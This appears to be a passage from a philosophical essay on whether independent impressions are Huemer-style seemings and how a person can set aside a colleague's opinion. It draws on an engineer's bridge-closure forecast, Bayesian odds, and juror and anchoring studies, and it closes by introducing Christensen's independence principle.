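"Thereby" means that the seeming justifies the belief by itself. When Huemer looks out of the window and it seems to him that there is a squirrel there, he doesn't have to notice that he is having a squirrel-like experience and then argue that such experiences are usually accurate to be justified in believing it. The principle makes it reasonable to trust appearances until one has grounds for doubt, but it doesn't guarantee that they are infallible or even generally reliable.

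The squirrel is a perceptual seeming. Huemer's example of an intellectual seeming, or intuition, is the thought that nothing completely blue is also red. It strikes you as true when you think about it, without your having to look at anything. He counts apparent memories and apparent awareness of one's own mind as seemings too. Impressions about logic or philosophy would be intellectual seemings, and so presumably would Nora's impression of the bridge, since she got it by thinking about a file.

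Huemer's main argument for the principle is that rejecting it is self-defeating. Apart from cases like wishful thinking and blind faith, he says, people believe what they do because of how things seem to them. A belief is justified only if it is based on something that provides justification. So if seemings justify nothing, almost no beliefs are justified, and neither is the belief that seemings justify nothing.

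Laurence BonJour objects that perhaps only some kinds of seeming justify beliefs. He trusts introspection and intuition to do so, but not sense experience. Huemer answers that a principle restricted to some seemings escapes his own argument only if the special feature of those seemings is also part of why people form their beliefs. For example, BonJour thinks an intuition has to present its content as necessary. But Huemer says people believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and would believe it even if it didn't also seem necessary.

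BonJour also thinks we need some reason to believe that appearances are reliable before we rely on them. Huemer replies that if seemings need such support, then so does whatever supports them, and so on without end. On Huemer's view, Nora can trust her own reading of the file before she knows anything about her record as a forecaster.

### What kind of state is a seeming?

Huemer needs seemings to be something other than beliefs, since a belief that justified itself would be circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Richard Foley's example of someone who has almost enough evidence to be justified in believing a claim, and believes it anyway. If believing the claim supplied some justification, her belief would push her over the threshold. It is much less strange if she crosses the threshold because the claim comes to seem true.

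Illusions are one reason to think that seemings are not beliefs. Huemer also gives an example from mathematics. It seems obvious that for any condition you can state, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. But no set contains exactly the sets that don't contain themselves, because such a set would contain itself if and only if it didn't. People who know this proof no longer believe the general claim, but according to Huemer it still seems true to them.

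Some philosophers think that a seeming is an inclination to believe. David Armstrong and George Pitcher proposed this for sense experience, and Ernest Sosa and Michael Lynch have proposed something similar for intuitions. Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux hold that intuitions are inclinations to believe. On this view, Nora is just inclined to believe that closure is likely, and has no additional inner state in which it appears likely.

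Huemer has three objections to the view that an appearance is just an inclination to believe. Someone may be so sure that an appearance is an illusion that she isn't inclined to believe it. People can also be inclined to believe things that don't seem true to them, as when a man tends to think he will go to heaven because he wants to go there. Finally, the way things seem explains what people are inclined to believe. Huemer is disposed to think there is a white cat on the couch because that is how things appear to him. The appearance couldn't explain the disposition if they were the same thing.

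Huemer treats a seeming as a distinct kind of experience whose content is a claim. George Bealer and Elijah Chudnoff also treat intuitions as a distinctive kind of state. Michael DePaul doubts that a visual experience, a memory and an intuition share any interesting feature that would make them all seemings. Huemer admits that he can't define the common feature and doesn't think anyone can. Instead, he contrasts being drawn to a claim because it just seems true with being drawn to it because you want it to be true, because you want to fit in with people who believe it, or because believing it will annoy your parents.

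The inclination view fits Answer Key better than Huemer's first objection suggests. You probably do feel tempted to write down 3, just as dieters are still tempted by cake. But the temptation can fade before the impression does. The radiologist who has seen the biopsy results of many such shadows may feel no pull towards calling this one harmless, though it looks harmless to her. Barnett defines his "inclination" as a judgment with some of the evidence left out, so it isn't an inclination to believe in this sense either.

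### Where impressions are unlike seemings

If independent impressions were seemings, we would expect any two people with different impressions to differ in how things seem to them. Barnett's logicians Ash and Jet fit this prediction. Even after their credences match, the disputed claim may still seem true to Ash and false to Jet, and each may still have the original reasoning in mind.

The comparison with illusions fails, though, when a person's own evidence exposes the illusion. If you measure the two Müller-Lyer lines yourself, they still look unequal, but your independent impression is surely that they are equal. Mathematicians who have worked through the proof about sets have the independent impression that the general claim is false, even if it still seems true to them. An independent impression is a person's verdict on all her core evidence, whereas a seeming can survive almost any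 amount of evidence against it.

This also applies to evidence about your own reliability. If Nora learns that she had a fever when she read the file, the corrosion figures may look just as alarming, but her independent impression, as Aird defines it, should move. Her seeming could therefore stay at 0.6 while her independent impression moved to 0.5.

Huemer could reply that people have several seemings at once. The lines look unequal, but given the ruler's readings, it also seems that they must be equal. He calls the second kind of seeming an inferential appearance, in which it seems that, given certain premises, a conclusion must be true or probably is. An independent impression could then be the inferential appearance that all of a person's core evidence produces. This is a much better candidate than how the lines look.

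It also helps with impressions that come from long calculations. Suppose Nora got her 0.6 by entering forty figures in a spreadsheet. It seems to her that the figures are accurate and that they lead to 0.6, but the result itself doesn't strike her as true in the way that "nothing is both blue and red" does. In *Inferential Seemings*, Chudnoff describes a felt difference between following an argument to its conclusion and merely accepting each step without seeing how the conclusion follows from the premises. A person has an inferential seeming only when they follow the argument.

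But many impressions come from merely keeping up with the reasoning. Nora may check every line of the spreadsheet and accept the total without any sense of why it isn't 0.4. She has no inferential seeming, on Chudnoff's description, yet 0.6 is plainly her own assessment and doesn't depend on Omar's. Long reasoning can also make an impression weaker than the seemings behind it. Suppose she goes through twenty steps, each of which seems right and is 97 per cent likely to be right. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that she made no mistake is only about 54 per cent (0.97^20). If she allows for this, she may be hesitant about the conclusion even though each step seemed clearly right.

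Huemer doesn't need the conclusion itself to seem true. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, a blog post based on his side of a debate published in 2024, a detective believes a suspect is guilty because the suspect's DNA was at the crime scene. Huemer thinks that if we keep asking what the belief about the DNA rests on, we will arrive at appearances, such as an investigator seeing a hair on the floor. By the same reasoning, Nora's 0.6 could be justified because it starts from things that seem true to her. This is a sensible account of why her impression is justified, but it makes the impression a conclusion that rests on seemings, not a seeming itself.

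Numbers are a further difficulty. On one reading, it seems to Nora that the probability of closure is 0.6, but it's doubtful that closure seems 0.6 likely to her rather than 0.58. Huemer makes a similar point about lengths in the same post. Two lines never look exactly equal, only equal to within what the eye can tell. It might seem to Nora that closure is somewhat more likely than not, and the 0.6 would then be her attempt to put a number on that.

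On another reading, the number measures the strength of a seeming. Huemer's 2007 revision allows for weak seemings, and a 0.6 could be a weak seeming that the bridge will close. This reading fails for low probabilities. Someone who thinks a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance doesn't have an extremely weak seeming that it will win. You may also have no seeming in either direction about both a coin you know to be fair and a question you know nothing about, though your views of them are very different. So the probability has to be part of what seems true, and even then it can only be vague.

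Some impressions have no felt pull. A year after writing her forecast, Nora may remember that she got 0.6 and be able to find her notes and defend them, but no longer feel any pull toward that number. She now has an apparent memory of having reached a conclusion. Most people would still say that her independent impression is 0.6. Barnett doesn't treat the felt pull as essential either. He asks whether an inclination is a distinctive mental state or just one of a person's countless conditional judgments, and answers that it is "more the latter", though people tend to feel inclinations more vividly than most conditional judgments.

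This suggests that seemings often accompany impressions and are most prominent in logic, mathematics and philosophy, where a person can hold a whole problem in mind at once. In a forecast about a bridge, "how it seems to me" is mostly a loose way of saying "what I get when I work it out".

### Seemings with bad causes

We don't usually call people irrational for how things seem to them, such as when they see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal. But an impression can be irrational, like that of Barnett's logician Sage, whose answer rests on a dropped negation sign. If Sage's impression is a seeming, phenomenal conservatism appears to imply that it gave her justification until she had reason to doubt it.

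Huemer accepts something close to this. Suppose someone makes a fallacious inference that seems perfectly good to him, and he has no reason to suspect it. One option is to limit the principle to beliefs that don't rest on inference. Another, which Huemer has defended, is to say that the person ought to accept the conclusion. As far as the person can tell, nothing is wrong with the inference, so he couldn't rationally explain refusing to accept it.

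Critics find a similar problem in perception. In Susanna Siegel's example, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry. Her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, an effect philosophers call cognitive penetration. She doesn't know this is happening, so the principle implies that the look of Jack's face gives her some justification for thinking he is angry. Her groundless belief would then have produced support for itself. Peter Markie raises a related worry with the example of a person to whom a walnut tree seems, because of a brain malfunction, to have been planted on 24 April 1914.

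Huemer points out that any normal adult would have a defeater for the belief about the tree, because people know that they can't tell a tree's planting date by looking at it. He adds that it is hard to imagine what such an experience would be like, so we shouldn't put much trust in our reactions to it. Jill is a more realistic case. Matthew Skene suggests that the critics may be confusing an evaluation of Jill with an evaluation of her new belief, and that she is irrational while the belief is rational. Chris Tucker suggests that her belief is justified but that she is to blame for it and falls short of knowledge.

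In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer compares such people to someone who, because of an irrational belief, writes in his diary that he stroked a black cat when he had really stroked a dog. Ten years later he has forgotten the incident, reads the entry and believes it. Huemer says the man is now justified because his current evidence supports what he believes, even though an unjustified belief produced that evidence.

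The diary is a good analogy for Jill, who can't tell where the look of Jack's face came from. It works less well for independent impressions reached by reasoning. Sage's working is still on the page, and someone could find the missing negation sign. If Nora's fear of old steel bridges made the rust in the photographs look worse than it was, she may be blameless for finding them alarming, but she still misjudged the file. Anyone who wants to use her impression, including Nora, would want to know about the fear. Even if phenomenal conservatism is right about what Jill may believe, it doesn't capture this kind of criticism.

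### What disagreement does to a seeming

Suppose, though, that an impression is a seeming, as in Answer Key. Phenomenal conservatism then gives you some justification for believing that the answer is 3. The answer key can defeat that justification, because it is evidence both that the answer is 4 and that your working went wrong. Omar's 0.1 counts against Nora's 0.6 in both ways, but less strongly.

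Phenomenal conservatism gives you *some* justification when there are no defeaters, but it doesn't settle how much is left when you weigh a seeming against someone else's opinion. Phenomenal conservatives can therefore be as deferential as they like, and Huemer himself has defended a very deferential policy.

Huemer (2005), in *Is critical thinking epistemically responsible?*, considers an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy, such as gun control or evolution. She can adopt the view that most experts hold (Credulity), suspend judgment (Skepticism), or assess the arguments for herself, giving no weight to the fact that an expert accepts them (Critical Thinking). Textbooks tend to recommend Critical Thinking, but Huemer argues that in normal cases it is never the best of the three.

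If the experts agree, thinking for yourself leads you either to the same view, which gains you nothing, or to a different one, which is probably wrong. If the experts disagree, even well-informed people are evidently unreliable on the question, so you probably are too. He compares this to having two measuring devices, one 80 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent accurate. If you can use only one, you should use the more accurate one, even if the other is your own eyes.

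An obvious objection is that you could use both the experts' opinions and your own impression. Huemer replies that your own impression would then have "very little relative weight". Suppose, for illustration, that you are right 60 per cent of the time, each of three experts is right 80 per cent of the time, and all your errors are independent. If all three experts say p, the odds on p are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5 per cent. If you examine the question and get not-p, the odds fall to 64 to 1.5, or about 97.7 per cent.

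Your impression could also do harm if you give it too much weight, as Huemer thinks people are tempted to do. If you disagree with just one of these experts, the expert will be right about 73 per cent of the time. But if you wrongly think that you are 90 per cent reliable, you will put the chance that you are right at 69 per cent and side with yourself. Thomas Grundmann is similarly strict, arguing in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) that we should typically defer to experts without using any of our own reasons about the subject.

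Huemer allows exceptions. Critical Thinking may be the only option for a decision in your own life that no expert has discussed. It may also be best when ordinary people are likely to do better than the experts and you have good grounds, beyond the mere possibility of bias, to think that many experts are biased or haven't seriously tried to assess the arguments.

Barnett agrees with Huemer about what to believe, but not about what to teach. He thinks students could learn to form their own inclinations by looking directly at the arguments, while basing their final opinions mostly on what experts think. He tentatively suggests that forming their own inclinations would help them understand things, argue better and explain their views without appealing to authority. It would also prepare them for the many questions on which no expert opinion is available. Huemer replied to a related point that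 benefits like these don't make the practice *epistemically* rational, by which he means good for getting true beliefs on the question at hand. That seems right, but Barnett's proposal doesn't depend on the practice being epistemically rational, because students who follow his advice have the same final beliefs as those who follow Huemer's, and also have an impression of their own.

### Does your own seeming count for more?

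The philosopher Peter van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis rejected this, though he knew and understood every argument that van Inwagen could offer. In *Quam dilecta*, van Inwagen (1994) calls Lewis "a philosopher of truly formidable intelligence and insight and ability" and asks how he can be justified in keeping his own belief. His best guess is that he has some insight that Lewis lacks, and that he can't communicate it.

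*Reasonable Disagreement*, a post on the Overcoming Bias blog, tries to argue on van Inwagen's behalf that he has an incommunicable insight. The argument is that philosophers disagree on many important questions, and since the beliefs they can communicate to each other can't fully explain why, some incommunicable beliefs must. This overlooks a simpler explanation, that some philosophers assess the shared arguments badly. Even if the argument works, it doesn't show who has the insight, since Lewis could have used it to explain why van Inwagen was wrong.

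Richard Feldman replies to van Inwagen that each side may have its own sense of insight, but each knows that the other has one too. Feldman sees no reason for either of them to favour an insight simply because it is his own. Van Inwagen's sense of insight may be a real seeming that, on Huemer's principle, gives him some justification. But he also knows about Lewis's opposing sense of insight, which is a reason to doubt his own.

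Huemer's 2005 paper raises the same problem for students. An undergraduate tells you that he has studied ethics carefully and concluded that non-cognitivism is right, meaning that moral statements don't express beliefs that could be true or false. You probably won't adopt the view because of his report. Huemer asks why the student's careful study gives him a good reason to accept the view if it doesn't give you one. Saying that it gives a reason only to him means accepting what Huemer calls an agent-centred norm, on which using a method gives you a reason that people who know you used it don't get. If you doubt the student's conclusion because you know that other careful students have reached different ones, he should take that into account too once you tell him.

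Phenomenal conservatism itself looks agent-centred. Nora's seeming gives her justification directly, while Omar's gives her none until she learns about it and has some reason to trust him. But this difference in how she gets justification doesn't imply that one seeming gives her more than the other. Suppose you read one thermometer yourself and a friend reads you another over the phone. You can use his reading only if you trust him, but if you know that he is honest and that both thermometers are equally accurate, you have no reason to favour your own.

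Ralph Wedgwood (2010) thinks the direct route does matter. In *The moral evil demons*, he argues that your own current intuitions can guide your reasoning directly, but other people's beliefs can't. He thinks this justifies a "fundamental trust" in your own perspective that you needn't extend to people who disagree. On his view, learning that they disagree may rationally lower your confidence, but it doesn't force you to give up your moral beliefs altogether. David Enoch bases a related view on the fact that nobody can step outside the first-person standpoint.

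Wedgwood's argument is most convincing when you don't know how reliable anyone is. People have to start by trusting their own intuitions, because they need intuitions to decide whom else to trust, and Huemer's reply to BonJour implies much the same. But Nora knows that she and Omar have equally good records. Fundamental trust explains why she didn't need that information before relying on her own reading, but it gives her no reason to ignore it now. Moral questions, Wedgwood's subject, are different because they have no agreed track records.

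Robert Pasnau defends a kind of self-trust in disagreements on the grounds that people value it for its own sake. He contrasts his proposal with Allan Hazlett's attempt to show that such trust is epistemically rational. If Pasnau is right, some people have a reason to stick to their views that isn't a reason to think the views are true, so it wouldn't make Nora's 0.6 a better forecast.

Anyone who wants to report a seeming and rely on it at the same time also faces a problem. Kevin McCain and Luca Moretti argue that if an appearance justifies belief through its felt forcefulness, it stops doing so once the person becomes reflectively aware of having it. While Huemer attends only to the squirrel, its appearance justifies his belief. If he starts to think "I am having an appearance of a squirrel", he is attending to a fact about his own mind, and he needs a reason to think that such appearances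 are accurate. Moretti (2017), in *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness*, extends the problem to inferential appearances, though he also suggests a possible response for their defenders.

Phenomenal conservatives dispute this, and it would be surprising if merely noticing an experience destroyed its value. But if McCain and Moretti are right, the problem arises whenever someone labels a view as an independent impression. To tell Omar "my impression is 0.6", Nora has to think of the 0.6 as her impression, and she then has to ask how accurate her impressions usually are, just as she would ask about his.

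## Can other people's opinions be set aside once heard?

Nora can tell Omar that her impression is 0.6 because she had that number before he spoke. Suppose she never wrote it down, and a month later the county asks for her independent view of the bridge, to set beside Omar's. She remembers only that Omar said 0.1 and that she now thinks 0.35. To answer, she has to take his forecast out of her credence. She needs a procedure for removing evidence from a probability, and she has to be able to follow it.

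### The arithmetic of removing evidence

The procedure is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A credence of 0.6 is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When Nora learns something, she multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio. This is how probable the new evidence is if the bridge will close, divided by how probable it is if the bridge will stay open. So:

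final odds = starting odds × ratio for the core evidence × ratio for the testimony

Suppose one in five of the county's old bridges closes within ten years, which gives Nora starting odds of 0.25. Suppose too that what she found in the file is six times as probable for a bridge that will close. That takes her to 1.5. Omar's forecast then takes her down to a credence of 0.35, which is odds of about 0.54, so the ratio for his testimony must be about 0.36:

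0.25 × 6 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54

To remove the testimony, she divides 0.54 by 0.36. This returns her to odds of 1.5 and a credence of 0.6.

She can do this only if she knows the ratio, and the 0.36 here came from the number she has forgotten. If she guesses that the ratio was 0.5, she will get a credence of 0.52. If she guesses 0.2, she will get 0.73.

She could try to work out the ratio from Omar's record. About one in ten of the bridges he gives a 0.1 chance of closing do close, which is odds of 0.11. Someone who knew only that one in five old bridges closes would therefore go from odds of 0.25 to 0.11 on hearing his forecast, a ratio of 0.44. But if Nora divides by 0.44, she gets 0.55 instead of 0.6, because the 0.44 applies to someone who hasn't read the file. Nora has read the same file as Omar, so his forecast is evidence about her reading of it as well as about the bridge. How much it should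 move her depends on her own reading of the file, which is what she is trying to recover.

Omar would have a similar problem if someone had written Nora's number on the cover of his copy. He might remember exactly how much it changed his estimate before he opened the file, but the right amount to subtract after he reads the file is generally different.

### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science need to set evidence aside for a different reason. In 1915, Einstein explained why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, which astronomers had known for more than fifty years. Physicists usually count the extra shift among the best early evidence for general relativity. But on a common account, evidence supports a theory if learning it raises the theory's probability, and learning a fact can't do that if everyone is already certain of it. Clark Glymour raised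 this problem of old evidence in 1980. Barnett notes in *Six Roles for Inclination* that the natural response is to ask how far the theory's probability would fall if we lost the evidence. Nora is asking the same thing about Omar's forecast.

Bayesians, who treat credences as probabilities, have a standard rule for gaining evidence, called conditionalisation. When you learn something, you adopt the credence you previously had on the supposition that it was true. They have no equally standard rule for losing evidence, because different earlier credences can lead to the same later one. Nora's 0.35, for example, could have come from either 0.6 or 0.9.

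Michael Titelbaum's suppositional consistency constraint requires people to respect their conditional probabilities whether they gain evidence or lose it. If Nora lost Omar's forecast from her evidence, her credence in closure *supposing* he had said 0.1 should still be 0.35. That seems right, but both starting points satisfy the constraint, so it doesn't determine which one she should return to.

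In separate works of 1999, James Joyce and David Christensen measured support by comparing a theory's probability given the evidence with its probability given that the evidence is false. This can't restore Nora's impression either, because learning that Omar did not say 0.1 would also have been news to her. Suppose she had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that he would say it. To be consistent, she should have gone up to about 0.77 on learning that he hadn't, because 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.77 is about 0.6. Her impression of 0.6, which doesn't depend on knowing his opinion, lies between 0.35 and 0.77.

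Another approach uses hypothetical priors, the credences a person would have with no evidence at all. Her credence at any time should be her hypothetical prior conditional on all the evidence she has then. To set aside a piece of evidence, she conditions on everything else. This removes it exactly, but Nora has no list of hypothetical priors to consult. She would have to judge again what the file supports, which is what forming an impression means.

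It also matters whose priors these are, because an ideal reasoner's would show only what Nora ought to have thought. Barnett found much the same difficulty with defining an inclination by what a perfect reasoner would conclude. So the formal methods can keep her numbers consistent, but they can't supply a number she no longer has.

### What goes when the testimony goes

Even if Nora had the right ratio, Omar's forecast might have changed her other beliefs. Barnett discusses this using two cases. In Tautology, Ash's team is in a contest and must say whether a proposition p is a tautology. Ash draws up a truth table and finds p true on every line. She remembers that "tautology" means a logical truth, so she thinks the answer is yes. Then she sees that Violet disagrees, and decides she has probably misremembered the word and that it means a contradiction.

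Ash can now reach Violet's answer by her own working, since p is true on every line and so isn't a contradiction. But Barnett thinks she is still inclined to think p is a tautology, because her only reason for the new definition is that Violet disagreed. When she sets aside the disagreement, she has to set aside the definition too.

In Double-checking, Ash gets p and Violet gets not-p. This prompts Ash to recheck her work, and she finds a mistake. She corrects it and gets not-p. Barnett thinks Ash's inclination has changed in this case. Violet's answer led her to recheck her work, but Ash can justify not-p without mentioning Violet.

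Omar's opinion can influence Nora's impression as long as her justification doesn't rely on it. If his forecast of 0.1 prompts her to recheck the file and she finds that she misread a column, her corrected figure is still her own impression. But if Omar's lack of worry is her only reason for deciding that "moderate corrosion" is milder than she had thought, she should set aside that interpretation along with his forecast.

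Barnett's test allows one kind of influence that someone collecting independent estimates would probably want to exclude. Omar's number is lower than Nora's, so she rereads the file looking for reasons why hers is too high, finds one and stops. If he had said 0.9, she might have looked for reasons why hers was too low, and found one of those instead. Each correction would be sound, and she could defend it without mentioning Omar, but in both cases her impression would have moved towards his number even though the file is the same. She can avoid this by checking the whole file with equal care in both directions, which takes much longer than stopping at the first explanation for the gap.

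### Can people do it?

Psychologists have tested whether jurors can ignore evidence they have heard when a judge tells them to. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) is a meta-analysis of 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and a judge's instruction to ignore it didn't eliminate the effect. According to the legal commentary *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), general instructions worked particularly badly when they didn't explain why the evidence was excluded.

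A more recent paper, *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024), measures how much influence remains. Its preregistered online studies recruited 1,432 people in the United States to act as jurors in the case of a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. There were six pieces of evidence on each side, and some participants also heard about an illegal wiretap in which he admitted the theft. The conviction rates for each group, calculated from the reported odds, were as follows:

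| What the jurors heard | Odds of a guilty verdict | Share convicting |
|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 1.3 | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 16.0 | 94% |
| Wiretap, told to disregard it | 4.6 | 82% |
| Wiretap, told that it violated his rights | 4.7 | 83% |
| Wiretap, warned that ignoring it is hard and asked to try | 3.0 | 75% |
| Wiretap, offered $0.50 to match jurors who never heard it | 3.1 | 75% |

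The wiretap multiplied the odds of conviction by about 12.5. Ignoring it completely would have divided the odds by the same amount, but the plain instruction divided them by only about 3.4. Dividing by 3.4 twice is roughly the same as dividing by 12, so in this multiplicative sense the instruction removed about half the effect. If Nora also removed only half the effect of Omar's forecast, she would report about 0.47 as her impression. This is only an illustration, because the experiment measured group verdicts rather than individual credences.

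The 75 per cent doesn't show that the jurors failed to set the wiretap aside, although the cash bonus looks like the best test of whether they could. The bonus rewarded jurors for matching the majority verdict of those who never heard the wiretap, and 56 per cent of that group convicted. A juror who set the wiretap aside perfectly and guessed the majority correctly would therefore have voted guilty.

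Engel and colleagues also told jurors about the defendant's earlier convictions or earlier suspicions against him. They expected a strong effect, and kept running new versions when they didn't find one. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, had a similar result with 624 mock jurors in a murder case. Mentioning an old conviction made no significant difference to verdicts (an odds ratio of 1.05), so there was no effect for the judge's instruction to remove.

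They also tested a package of four measures. The defence questioned why the prosecution had raised the conviction, the judge explained why it was inadmissible, and the jurors promised in advance to disregard such evidence and gave advice on how future jurors could do so. Jurors who got only the instruction had 1.47 times the odds of convicting compared with jurors who got the whole package. This is weak evidence, because the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049) and the four groups as a whole did not differ significantly. Jurors who got the package also convicted slightly less often than those who never heard about the conviction, so the package may just have made people more reluctant to convict.

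### Unable or unwilling?

In *Intentionally "Biased"* (2019), Dietvorst and Simonsohn argue that people who fail to ignore what they have heard mostly don't want to ignore it. In two studies using classic set-ups, most participants said they wanted to use the information they were supposed to ignore. In a third, the information affected only the people who wanted to use it. Wanting to use it may not be why it affected them, since people who find a fact convincing may both want to use it and be swayed by it. But their mock trial supports the idea that motivation matters. According to Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know*, jurors were more likely to ignore illegally obtained evidence the more fully the researchers explained why it was inadmissible.

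Engel and colleagues found no such benefit from explaining that the wiretap violated the defendant's rights. The kind of reason may matter. Sandberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which jurors convicted less often when told that a wiretap was unreliable than when told that the police had obtained it illegally. People seem to find it easier to set aside information they think is unreliable. That would make Omar's forecast harder for Nora to set aside, because she thinks it is good. If she wants the county to see her as a good forecaster, she also has a motive to let some of it into the number she calls her own.

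On the other hand, she can easily accept the reason for leaving it out. The county already has Omar's forecast and wants another that doesn't depend on it. A juror who acquits someone who confessed on tape may feel he is choosing to ignore the truth, but she isn't choosing to ignore the truth about the bridge. She also doesn't have to act on 0.6. Her task is therefore more like a calculation than a verdict, and jury research may overstate how badly she would do.

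### Anchors, hindsight and the estimates of others

Wanting to ignore a number may not be enough, because numbers can affect estimates even when they aren't evidence. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard example in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it also affects estimates of probability. Scott Plous found that people gave lower estimates of the chance of nuclear war if he first asked whether it was above or below 1 per cent than if he first asked about a very high figure.

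The wheel has nothing to do with the United Nations, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. This division therefore can't correct for anchoring. Even if Nora goes back to the file and works out her estimate from the beginning, having 0.1 in mind may pull the new estimate down.

Remembering the old number is unreliable too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to think events were more predictable than they were. An outcome is much stronger evidence than a colleague's opinion, so Omar's forecast would probably distort Nora's memory less.

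Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions, such as the length of a national border, five times in a row. Some of them saw other people's answers between rounds. The estimates of those who did became more alike and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

Simon Farrell replied that the individual students did become more accurate, which is what matters to someone trying to find out how long the border is. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola later found that the group's average can also improve, because people whose first estimates are worse tend to revise them more. They also found that a well-connected individual can pull the whole group towards his own estimate.

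Participants in all these group studies were free to use what they saw, so the studies don't test whether anyone could have ignored it. The researchers measured what a group gains or loses by sharing estimates, which they could do only because they had recorded the first round.

### Opinions absorbed long ago

So far Nora has known which opinion to leave out, but people often remember a claim long after they have forgotten where they heard it. Hanson's question about the half-remembered encyclopedia entry raised this problem. Nora may think that bridges of this type age badly because a lecturer told her so thirty years ago. She probably can't remember whether he showed the class inspection data, which would be core evidence she has absorbed, or only gave his opinion, which would be testimonial evidence and strictly should be left out.

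Another reader of *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, the 2009 post Hanson commented on, pointed out that some languages mark this distinction in their grammar. In Eastern Pomo, a verb takes one of four endings, depending on whether the speaker knows something directly, sensed it without seeing it, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English speakers can hold a belief for years without noticing which of these applies to it.

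Leaving out everything learned from other people would exclude too much. As a comment on Gertler's *Share Impressions Before Credences* (2018) pointed out, almost all information comes from outside, even the GDP of the United States. Leaving out only other people's opinions would still go too far. Barnett gives the example of a historian who thinks a past philosopher believed p, partly because the philosopher's contemporaries thought so. Their opinions are testimonial evidence in Barnett's sense, but it would be absurd for the historian to ignore them, especially if the contemporaries had talked to the philosopher. Barnett accepts that testimony shouldn't always be set aside, but doesn't offer a rule for the exceptions.

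In practice, people remove the opinions that they can identify and that the person asking wants removed. Nora leaves out Omar's forecast but keeps her lecturer's view, whether or not the lecturer had data. Her impression is independent of Omar, but perhaps not of other engineers who took the same course.

### Writing it down first

If Nora writes down "0.6" before she meets Omar, she doesn't have to remember or reconstruct the number later. Research on eyewitnesses suggests that this is worth doing. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) combined studies in which witnesses identified someone and then heard a comment such as "Good, you identified the suspect." Witnesses who heard this later remembered having been more certain at the time, having had a better view and having paid more attention. These effects were large, and they support the advice to record what witnesses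 say immediately after an identification.

Negative comments had a smaller effect. So Omar's agreement may distort Nora's memory of her confidence more than his disagreement would, although agreement gives her less reason to worry about it. If both of them had said 0.6, she might remember having been surer than she was, and the county would then be told that two separate readings of the file supported closure more strongly than they did.

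A record also helps other people avoid the double counting that Lewis warned about. In Gertler's example, Aaron thinks the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Max hears this, moves from 80 to 70, and reports only the 70. If Aaron knows that Max averaged the two estimates, he can work back to Max's 80, because 70 is halfway between 60 and 80. Otherwise, he needs Max to have kept his first number and be willing to share it. Another commenter on Gertler's post agreed with the principle but said people rarely follow it.

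However, writing an estimate down can make people slow to change it when they get new evidence. Thomas Gruca studied students who traded real-money contracts on the box-office takings of 18 films released between 1998 and 2008. According to the University of Iowa's *New study shows people are reluctant to change their minds*, prices hardly moved when the first weekend's takings came out. Gruca attributes this to an assignment that made the students explain their forecasts in writing before trading, and earlier studies had also found that people hold beliefs more firmly once they have written them down. The first weekend's takings were core evidence, so the students should have changed their independent impressions as well as their final forecasts. Writing her estimate down could similarly make Nora slow to accept new facts about the bridge, as well as slow to listen to Omar.

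The record also goes out of date. Suppose the county sends a new inspection report six months later. Nora's impression should now take account of it, but she has known Omar's forecast for half a year. She can start from her recorded 0.6 and ask only how much the report should change it, which is easier than reconstructing the whole estimate. But she still has to interpret the report, and if it is ambiguous, she may find it more reassuring than she would have before she heard his 0.1. If the county needs an estimate that Omar hasn't influenced at all, it would do better to give the file and the new report to another engineer who hasn't spoken to either of them, much as a court can declare a mistrial and start again with a new jury.

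## What does Christensen's independence principle do with one's own impression?

To give the county an independent forecast, Nora has to leave out Omar's opinion. But when she decides what to believe herself, David Christensen thinks she should set aside her own reasoning about the bridge while she judges how seriously to take Omar's disagreement.

Christensen's independence principle, stated in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), applies when I learn that somebody disagrees with me about a claim, P. Before I decide whether to change my mind, I have to judge how seriously to take the other person's belief, and I may not use the reasoning that led me to my own view of P when I do so.

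Christensen meant his independence principle to stop people from dismissing a dissenter merely because she dissents. Without it, someone who believes P could argue that P is true, so anyone who denies it has made a mistake this time, however reliable she usually is. A layman could use the same argument against any number of experts.

### Splitting the bill

Suppose you and a friend are splitting a restaurant bill of $71.20. You agree to add a 20 per cent tip and round each share up to the nearest dollar, and you each work out the share in your head. You halve the bill to get $35.60, add a tip of $7.12 and round $42.72 up to $43. Your friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed and checked with a calculator, you were right as often as she was. Neither of you is drunk or tired.

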